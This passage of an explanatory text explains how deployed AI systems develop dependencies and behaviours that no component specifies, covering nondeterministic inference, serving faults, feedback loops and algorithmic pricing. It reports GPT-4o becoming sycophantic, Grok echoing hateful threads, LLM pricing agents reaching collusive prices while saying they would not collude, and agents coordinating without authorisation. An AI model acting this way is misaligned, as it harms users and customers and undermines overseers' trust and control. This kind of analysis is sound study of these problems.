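According to xAI, these led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. The company also said the update was separate from the underlying language model.

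Quiroz-Gutierrez's article appeared about nine hours after the update. By then, anyone using the published file to explain Grok's replies was missing some of Grok's instructions. Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, points out that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. He also notes that the company updated the public collection by hand, so it could differ from what the bot was using.

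Anyone can tag Grok in a post on X, so an instruction to reflect the tone of a post applies to hateful posts too. A careful reader with the complete instructions might have seen that risk in advance. But the line reads like ordinary advice on style, and other instructions encouraged accuracy and neutrality. No one could tell from the text alone which instruction Grok would follow in a given thread, or how often.

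xAI's own investigation shows the same difficulty. Its engineers had every line and had already seen the offensive replies, but they still ran what they called "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the cause. In an ablation, an engineer removes one part of a system and runs it again to see what changes. This is also what Cherep and colleagues recommend for agents, whose behaviour they think evaluators must study by changing the conditions and observing the result. The account comes from a company explaining an embarrassing failure, and it gives no figures from the ablations, so outsiders can't judge how much each line contributed.

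An engineer who inspected the update and traced its effects might still have noticed that it added old instructions to the prompt. xAI says that it tests the bot, including its prompt, before releasing changes. Those tests either didn't cover this update or missed its effect.

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the same week, and it soon did something that its instructions did not mention. When users asked about controversial subjects, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering. As The Decoder reports, its prompt said nothing about Musk's views and told it to look for sources representing all sides. On harmless subjects, such as the best type of mango, it didn't look for his opinion. xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, is that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and looked for what its maker thought.

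xAI also described a simpler failure. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found a viral meme about the events of 8 July and answered "MechaHitler". xAI had removed the old instructions by then, but the search results put the name back into the model's context.

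## Which dependencies appear only when the system is serving users?

Two customers could send the refund agent the same message, with the same prompt, policy passages and notes in its context, and get different answers. This usually happens because the model picks its words partly at random. An engineer can turn off this randomness by setting the temperature, the number that controls it, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Even then, nearly all commercial services sometimes give different answers to identical requests.

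Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in their tutorial, *The Token Not Taken*, why controlling the random choice isn't enough. At higher temperatures, a developer can often make that choice repeatable by supplying a seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. But a seed doesn't make a supplier's service use the same serving conditions each time, and those conditions affect the arithmetic.

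### How other people's requests change the sum

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company published in September 2025, illustrates this with three digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but a machine that keeps three digits stores 1,250. Because each addition can lose something, the order of additions matters:

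(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10^20, so it is lost before the subtraction. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. The effect also occurs with less extreme numbers. When the company added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals, all very close to the true total of zero.

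The order changes in practice because a server handles requests from many users together, in a batch. The chip has many cores that work at the same time. With a large batch, each core can do whole sums on its own. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split one sum between several cores and then add their partial totals. Here is what that does to 1,230 + 4 + 4 + 4 on a machine that keeps three digits:

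| Batch | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large | One core adds from left to right: 1,234 becomes 1,230, three times over | 1,230 |
| Small | One core turns 1,230 + 4 into 1,230, another adds 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,238 becomes 1,240 | 1,240 |

The exact answer is 1,242. Neither method contains a mistake that a code reviewer could correct.

Differences like this pass through the model's layers and slightly alter the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Usually the same token still scores highest. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded an exception in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. From that token on, the two answers had different contexts, so they could keep diverging. In the refund agent, a different token early in a reply could lead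 the model to request the payment tool instead of asking the customer a question.

### Which tokens are most affected

A simple case with only two possible tokens shows why close contests are the vulnerable ones. If the model gives them scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, the probability of the first is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*z*₁ − *z*₂))

and a small change *δ* in the difference between the scores changes *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. If *δ* is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by about 2.5 percentage points and one of 20% by 1.6 points, but one of 99% moves by only 0.1 point.

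Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in real models. They ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion weights on four kinds of chip, alongside other requests, and repeated each configuration 50 times. Token scores varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. Versions of one model with 270 million to 12 billion weights gave similar results.

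The probability varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs for about 90% of the most likely candidate tokens, and by 5 points or more for only about 1%. These figures make the effect look smaller than it is, because most of the candidates had almost no chance of being chosen.

The refund agent would probably give consistent answers about a kettle bought last week, but less consistent ones about the 45-day-old kettle if agreeing and refusing were about equally likely. Fu and colleagues suggest that an evaluator might be able to estimate a model's exposure to this effect from a single run, by counting the tokens that had an almost equally likely alternative. They also point out that the effect persists at higher temperatures, because changed probabilities still affect which tokens are sampled.

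### Eighty answers at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The company got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, and a reader might not notice the difference. When the company replaced the parts of the software whose order of addition depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

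That last result is also relevant to a disagreement about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute the change to thread scheduling, in which parallel parts of a calculation can run in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and rejects it. It multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most models) and got exactly the same result each time. It also explains that when a model is producing text, the software normally has no step in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. The server's answers vary because the set of requests changes, and they would be exactly the same if the set were exactly the same.

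The company's explanation seems better for ordinary text generation, because fixing the order across batch sizes removed every difference in its test. The test used one model and one prompt, but if thread scheduling had caused the 80 versions, this change probably wouldn't have eliminated them.

The shop therefore has a latent dependency on how many other people are using the supplier's service. An engineer at the supplier could learn from the code that batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, but no file contains the number of requests that will arrive at a given time.

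### Different machines, different scores

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the hardware could affect a test result. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, one for each combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated this with different number formats. BF16, which is widely used because it saves memory and time, stores a number's significant digits in 7 bits, while FP32 uses 23.

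The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on two sets of maths problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

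AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a deviation of 9.15 points is slightly less than three problems. On MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, but its text varied much more. With BF16, over 90% of its MATH500 responses differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% with FP32. Different working evidently often led to the same final answer.

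The two DeepSeek models vary most because they are reasoning models, which write long working before they answer and so have more chances to diverge. On AIME'24, the first model's answer length had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5.

Results tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two. The effect of batch size is less clear, since Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches and Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones. This may be because Yuan and colleagues spread each model over two or four GPUs, while Fu and colleagues used a single GPU and changed the other requests in the batch, but neither experiment tested this explanation. A shop can't yet assume that its agent will be more consistent at quiet times or at busy ones.

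These experiments show that a single run at temperature zero tests a model on one particular set-up, and that a different result on another set-up doesn't prove that the weights changed. None of the experiments covers the largest commercial models.

### Anthropic's three faults

Faults in the serving stack can reduce the quality of an answer much more than rounding, which usually has little effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse between early August and early September 2025. The faults overlapped, which made each one harder to find. Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and sells access through its own service and those of Amazon and Google.

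On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, which would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, which accidentally sent many more ordinary requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

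The routing was also "sticky", so if one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones would probably go there too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period.

On 25 August, Anthropic had also installed a faulty configuration on its servers that use Google's TPU chips. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

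The compiler fault had the longest history. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a chip, and this one had a bug that an earlier repair had hidden:

1. In December 2024, engineers found that the software on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. They added a workaround.
2. They later traced the problem to number formats. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Different operations could then disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token could drop out.
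3. In late August 2025, they installed new code that removed this disagreement. They also deleted the workaround, because they believed it was no longer needed.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an approximate method, and the compiled version of it sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

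A code reviewer would probably have approved the change. The new code fixed a real problem, and deleting a workaround after fixing its cause is good practice. The approximate method gave correct results when engineers ran the same code on ordinary processors. On TPUs, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The symptoms depended on which operations ran before and after the method, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

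Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users' reports suggested the same fault. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, to be safe. The company then switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, which made the service slightly less efficient.

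### Why Anthropic's own tests missed them

Anthropic ran the system as well as reading its code. Before releasing a change to everyone, the company normally uses benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tries the change on a small group. These tests did not detect the loss of quality that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token in the middle of an answer may not change the final score. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

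Noise could easily hide the routing error. As a rough illustration, suppose a model answers 80% of benchmark questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go astray, its average score falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard error from chance alone is about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice. If 16% went astray, the score would fall by 3.2 points, enough to raise suspicion. But the benchmark would show this only if its questions went through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users, and gives the routing error as an example of what these tests should catch.

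The company did have evidence from real use. Users began complaining in early August, but at first their reports looked like normal variation in feedback. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, and engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Different faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't indicate a single cause. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when the user hadn't submitted them as feedback.

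This account comes from the company responsible and omits how much worse the affected answers were, but it is unusually detailed. It shows that the company did not find the faults quickly, even with access to all the code, the weights and the running servers. The refund shop would have had far less information. It could have noticed its agent making odd decisions, but its own files would have been the same as in July.

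### Dependencies on other people's systems

Problems like these are older than language models. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google listed many of them in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Technical debt is software engineers' term for work that a quick solution leaves for later. The paper argues that machine learning makes it easy to build a useful system quickly, but that maintaining the system is often very expensive. Besides feedback loops, it lists several dependencies that the refund agent could have.

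*Entanglement* means that the parts of a system can't be changed independently, or in the paper's slogan, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose the shop improves its policy database's search for warranty rules. Since each search returns five passages, a warranty rule may now push out the passage with the 30-day limit. Someone who tests only warranty questions will see the improvement but miss that the agent now approves more refunds for old kettles. Ordinary programs can have the same problem, as Anthropic's workaround shows, but programmers can usually limit it by keeping components separate, whereas everything in the refund agent ends up in one context.

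An *undeclared consumer* is a system that uses another system's output without the knowledge of that system's owner. For example, the shop's marketing team might have a script that reads the agent's notes and sends a discount code to any customer whose note contains "complaint". The discounts would stop if the shop told the agent to write "issue" instead, and thousands of customers would get a code if the shop told it to record every contact as a complaint. The agent's code contains no reference to the script. An inspector could find it by checking who has permission to read the notes, or the log of who has read them, but only if they thought to look outside the agent.

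*Data dependencies* are harder to control when someone else maintains the source. The shop's courier might start using "delivered" for parcels left in a locker as well as those handed to the customer. The agent would then refuse refunds to people who had never picked up their parcels. The refusal would follow the shop's policy, and the tracking data would be correct by the courier's new definition. If the courier announces its changes, the shop could guard against this by recording what each status means and stopping the agent from relying on one that has changed.

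### Removing a dependency, and the price

Engineers can remove some of these dependencies. Batch-invariant computation keeps the order of addition the same however many requests are in the batch. To combine 1,000 items, a common method splits them evenly among the cores it will use, for example into four parts of 250. Under a different load, it might use two parts of 500, which would change the rounding. The batch-invariant version always uses parts of a fixed size, such as 256, 256, 256 and 232, so other people's requests can't affect the order.

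The fixed method is slower because it sometimes suits the load poorly. When Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 requests to a smaller model on one GPU, the normal software took 26 seconds. Its first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 62% longer than normal. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, soon reduced this slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% across six tests, with a range of 24% to 46%. In one test of the normal mode, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs, while the new mode always produced one. The new mode also works at temperatures above zero if the user supplies a seed.

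LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. At the time, it did not work for models split in the usual way across more than two GPUs, or for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Support has been growing. Another serving program, vLLM, offers the same kind of option, and its *Batch Invariance* documentation lists several mixture-of-experts models among those the developers have checked.

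More precise arithmetic is an alternative that makes changed tokens rarer but, unlike a fixed order of calculation, does not completely prevent the batch from changing them. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With this method, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups.

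With either method, someone investigating a bad refund could rerun the conversation and get the same reply. To repeat the whole trajectory, the shop would also need to have saved the context and the tool results, as Hydari and Iqbal recommend. Neither method makes the reply correct. If the model scores agreeing and refusing almost equally for the old kettle, fixed arithmetic gives the same answer to every customer who sends exactly the same message, but adding "please" may change it. Fixed arithmetic also would not have sent Anthropic's misrouted requests to the right servers.

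A shop whose supplier doesn't offer reproducible answers can get a fairly stable test score by repeating each test at a normal temperature and averaging the results. Yuan and colleagues did this with BF16 on AIME'24. For the model whose single-run accuracy had varied by 9.15 points across set-ups, the average of 16 runs varied by 1.7 points and the average of 64 runs by 0.4. For the other reasoning model, the variation fell only from 1.5 points to 0.9. Running a test 64 times costs far more than running it once, but the shop pays for this only when it tests, while batch-invariant computation makes every conversation more expensive.

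## How do feedback and interaction produce behaviour that no component specifies?

With fixed arithmetic, the refund agent would respond the same way whenever it got the same context. But its past decisions help determine which contexts it gets, because its refunds influence what customers claim and what its memory contains.

Suppose two police districts each have a 10% chance of an incident on any given day. The police have one patrol, and an incident enters the records only if the patrol is there to see it. Each morning a program sends the patrol to the district with the higher recorded total. The totals start at 11 for the first district and 10 for the second, so the patrol goes to the first. The second district's total can't rise without a patrol there, so the program sends the patrol to the first district every day after that too. After 100 days, the expected totals are 21 and 10.

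Judging by the records, the first district now appears to have twice as much crime. No rule in the program gives that district priority, and in a one-day test the program would appear to use the data sensibly. The shop could create the same loop if its only human reviewer checked claims for whichever product had the most recorded false claims.

### Patrols in proportion to the records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a less crude rule, under which the program picks a district at random with odds that match the records. They describe it as an urn that holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for the first district and black for the second. Each day has two steps:

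1. Draw a ball, send the patrol to that ball's district, and put the ball back.
2. If the patrol finds an incident, add another ball of the same colour.

If the districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level that follows a Beta(*r*, *b*) distribution, where *r* and *b* are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 11 red and 10 black, the average is 52%, but the share could easily end up anywhere from about 31% to 73%. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The crime rate doesn't appear in the formula, so more patrols don't make the program more accurate.

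If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the program eventually sends every patrol to the district with 11%, while a split in proportion to crime would give that district 52%. This would take an extremely long time. Ignoring chance, the 11% district's total grows like the other district's total raised to the power 1.1. If both totals start equal, the 10% district's total has to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion (9^10) before patrols split nine to one. In a real police force, luck in the early records would matter far more than the extra percentage point.

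Larger differences between areas have faster effects. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, starting from 609 and 379 past incidents and using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Each ball in the urn also had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. Based on the crime rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share rose to 100%. Crimes that residents report enter the records wherever the patrol is, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

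The researchers' correction discards some of the incidents that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to the first district, the program drops 90% of the incidents found there and 10% of those found in the second. With equal crime rates, the first district then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of its incidents and the second 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so their records grow equally. The researchers also tested the correction in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing product, whose predictions had varied wildly from run to run. With the correction, the predictions stayed around the right ratio, though they were still noisy. The researchers only had to filter the data going into PredPol, without changing its code.

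The correction needs some patrols in both districts. If patrols always went to the district with the higher total, the correction would discard every incident from the first district and never receive any from the second. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is generous.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

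Let *θ* stand for a model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of the data that result when people use that model. Ordinary machine learning treats *D* as fixed. Here it changes with every new model, so an organisation that retrains on recent data follows the rule

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* with the lowest average error on data from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

A model is at a stable point if retraining it on the data it has produced gives the same model again. Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities:

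- *ε*, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. Formally, the distance between *D*(*θ*) and *D*(*θ*′) is at most *ε* times the distance between *θ* and *θ*′.
- *γ* measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model.
- *β* limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. This is because each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so if this number is below 1, the models get closer together every time.

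Suppose the shop forecasts each month what percentage of orders will lead to a refund claim, and gives the agent the forecast. When the forecast is high, the agent treats claims as normal and pays more readily. Customers hear about this and more of them claim. If 4% would claim anyway and each point on the forecast adds *ε* points, a forecast of *θ*% is followed by one of (4 + *εθ*)%. For squared error, *γ* equals *β*, so the condition is *ε* < 1.

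| Forecast | *ε* = 0.5 | *ε* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4% | 4% |
| After one retraining | 6% | 8.4% |
| After two | 7% | 13.2% |
| After three | 7.5% | 18.6% |
| After four | 7.75% | 24.4% |
| In the long run | 8% | Rises until something else stops it |

An inspector could discover this loop by drawing a diagram of how data flow from the forecast to the agent, from the agent to customers, and from customers' claims back to the forecast. Inspection could therefore reveal the loop before the shop had lost any money, whereas testers who don't suspect a loop may not run the system for long enough to see one. But the diagram is the same for both columns of the table, because *ε* depends on how customers react. To measure *ε*, the shop would have to run the system with different forecasts, for example by giving the agent a higher forecast in some randomly chosen regions and comparing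 the claims. The diagram may also be incomplete, because no file shows that customers share information on a forum.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, points out that if *ε* is too large, retraining may still settle down, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Retraining may also go back and forth forever. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Traffic could behave like this if a forecast of a jam kept enough drivers away to clear the road, and a forecast of a clear road brought them back.

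A forecast can settle down and still have a bad result. When *ε* is 0.5, the forecast ends at 8% and is exactly right, so it would pass any test of accuracy, but twice as many customers claim as would if the forecast had no influence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a stable model is within a constant times *ε*/*γ* of the most accurate one possible. That constant can be large, however, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model is the least accurate.

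### Training on users' approval

A loop of this kind probably contributed to a failure of ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can make the model more agreeable. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes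 they together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had run the model extensively before releasing it. The offline evaluations, which use stored test questions, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new model and comparing their responses with other users', and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.

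The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to please its raters would do well. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's earlier statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

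Someone who read the list of reward signals could have foreseen the risk, and people at OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But the list doesn't show whether a new signal will outweigh an old one. OpenAI's explanation is only an early assessment. OpenAI reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

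### Prices that nobody agreed on

Loops can also connect separate systems. Suppose the shop and one rival sell similar kettles, and each lets an algorithm set its price. Each algorithm's price affects the other's sales, and so affects what the other learns.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated such a market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each item costs the seller 1.00, and a seller who undercuts the rival gains customers but does not take all of them. The table gives each seller's profit in one round, on a scale that later researchers used for the same market. The last row is calculated from the paper's demand formula.

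| Shop's price | Rival's price | Shop's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 1.47 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 1.92 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| 1.65 | 1.92 | about 41 | about 20 |

At the competitive price, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would choose. It is hard to sustain because a seller who cuts its price to 1.65 gains about 7 in that round. But if the rival responds with a price war that lowers both prices to 1.47, each seller loses more than 11 per round compared with the monopoly price, so even one round of retaliation would make the cut unprofitable.

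The algorithms in the simulation used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each algorithm keeps a table with a row for every situation *s* (the prices that both sellers charged recently) and a column for every price *a* that it could charge next. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the algorithm updates one entry:

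*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *π* is the profit the algorithm has just earned, *s*′ is the new situation, *δ* is the weight it gives to future profit, and *α* controls how fast it learns. The maximum is over the prices *a*′ that it could charge next. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest entry in the current row, but sometimes it tries one at random.

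No line of this code refers to collusion, and the algorithms can't communicate. Across 1,000 sessions per experiment, they still typically reached prices somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. When one algorithm cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own for a limited time, then gradually returned to the old price. The update rule allows this pattern to develop because, once one algorithm has learned to respond to cuts with cuts, the other earns less after undercutting it, and the values it has stored for undercutting fall.

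Calvano and colleagues point out that high prices alone would not have shown this. In an earlier simulation by other researchers, algorithms that had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't punish anyone, restricted their output even more than those with memory. The algorithms without memory had probably failed to learn the best strategy.

Learning usually took hundreds of thousands of rounds. No theorem guarantees that two such algorithms will settle down, so Calvano and colleagues could check whether they did only after running them. In practice, the high prices are therefore weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. An inspector with both final tables could look up how each algorithm would respond to a price cut, but those tables don't exist until the algorithms have played each other.

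Later studies suggest that the result doesn't depend on a perfectly steady market. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learning algorithms still earned more than competitive profits when demand fluctuated and they could observe the changes. Calvano and colleagues found less collusion with more sellers, but still a substantial amount with three or four.

Real markets also provide evidence. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews a study of German petrol stations in places with two competitors. Profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the idea that the two programs produce the effect together, so an inspector who examined only one station's software could miss it. The review notes that an algorithm's design also affects whether prices end up competitive, particularly whether the algorithm learns from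 the profits other prices would have earned.

### Language models as price-setters

Q-learning needs so much practice that a shop would lose a lot of money while its algorithm learned, whereas language models come already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in the same market, with 300 rounds per run. In each round, each model received its instructions, its costs, an upper limit on sensible prices, up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales, and the plans it had written in the previous round. It then wrote new plans and chose a price. The two models could communicate only through their prices.

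The instructions told each model to maximise long-run profit and never suggested colluding or avoiding price wars. The researchers ran GPT-4 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One version repeated the importance of profit, while the other stated that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but under the first, prices were much higher and profits were close to those of a monopoly. When the researchers asked, the models with the first version also answered that lower prices sell more, so the second version didn't give them new information.

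In a later test, the researchers changed the second version to say that profit now is always better than profit later. This made almost no difference, although in theory it should weaken collusion, because a seller who cares less about the future has less to fear from retaliation. In February 2026 they reran the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the version that repeats the importance of profit.

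| Model and instructions | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-4, also told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.25 |
| GPT-5.2, told again to focus on profit | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 |

GPT-5.2's average price was about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but its profit was only 43% of the way. Some runs probably had prices that were too high or too far apart to maximize profit, which would hurt customers without helping the sellers much.

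To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset a run to an earlier round, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again, which would be impossible with human sellers. Prices went up. When they replaced the plans with advice to undercut the competitor, prices fell, by 0.05 on average with the first version of the instructions and 0.025 with the second. Such plans therefore affect prices, but fear of a price war may be only a small part of the explanation. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars, although others may have expressed the same concern in different words.

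When the researchers asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would collude, it replied that it wouldn't help anyone form a cartel and that doing so was illegal. An evaluator who relied on that answer, or on the harmless instructions, would have expected ordinary competition. The experiment is limited, because real markets are more complicated and the runs all lasted 300 rounds, but it shows that two sellers can end up with high prices without either intending it.

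### Testing the algorithm or auditing its prices

This is awkward for competition law, under which authorities usually look for an agreement between firms. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed testing the pricing algorithm itself. An authority could, for example, give the shop's algorithm a history in which the rival has just cut its price and see how it responds. Such a test can cover situations that have not yet occurred in the market. But the tester has to choose which histories to try, and an ordinary competitor would often respond to a rival's price cut with one of its own. To distinguish collusion from ordinary competition, the tester would need to find out whether the algorithm cuts its price further or for longer than short-term profit can explain.

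Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, instead propose a statistical audit of the data that sellers collect, which doesn't require anyone to understand the algorithm. In later work they measure calibrated regret, roughly how much more a seller would have earned by replacing each price it used with a better one, if the rival's prices had stayed the same. In the kettle market, a seller at 1.92 facing a rival at 1.92 could have earned about 41 instead of 33.75, so its regret is about 7 per round. At 1.47 against 1.47, its regret is zero. A seller that responds well to market conditions therefore has low regret, while two sellers that maintain a high price by threatening each other do not.

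A high figure doesn't prove collusion, since a badly designed algorithm may also miss better prices. The original audit also required an algorithm to try every possible price at least occasionally, so that the auditor could estimate what each would have earned. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement by calculating the highest regret consistent with the data. It also explains why the audit has to consider each price separately. If the audit only compared the seller's total profit with what the best single fixed price would have earned, a rival could still manipulate a passing algorithm into charging high prices.

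They acknowledge one serious weakness in the audit, which an algorithm can pass by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. In the kettle market, if the auditor believed that a kettle cost the seller about 1.53 instead of 1.00, a price of 1.92 would look like a competitive response to the rival's 1.92. An auditor could reduce this risk by checking invoices.

Testing the algorithm shows more about how it would respond to a rival, while auditing the data shows more about what customers have paid. Both depend on the algorithm having run. The language-model experiments show that reading the instructions is a poor substitute, but authorities may still expect firms to understand their software. According to Fish and colleagues, US Justice Department official Daniel Glad said in May 2026 that a company can't claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there knows how its pricing technology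 works.

### Conventions among language models

Agents can coordinate without competing in a market or having a shared task. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents had coordinated with one another in ways nobody had authorised. Experiments with much simpler agents make it easier to see how coordination can begin.

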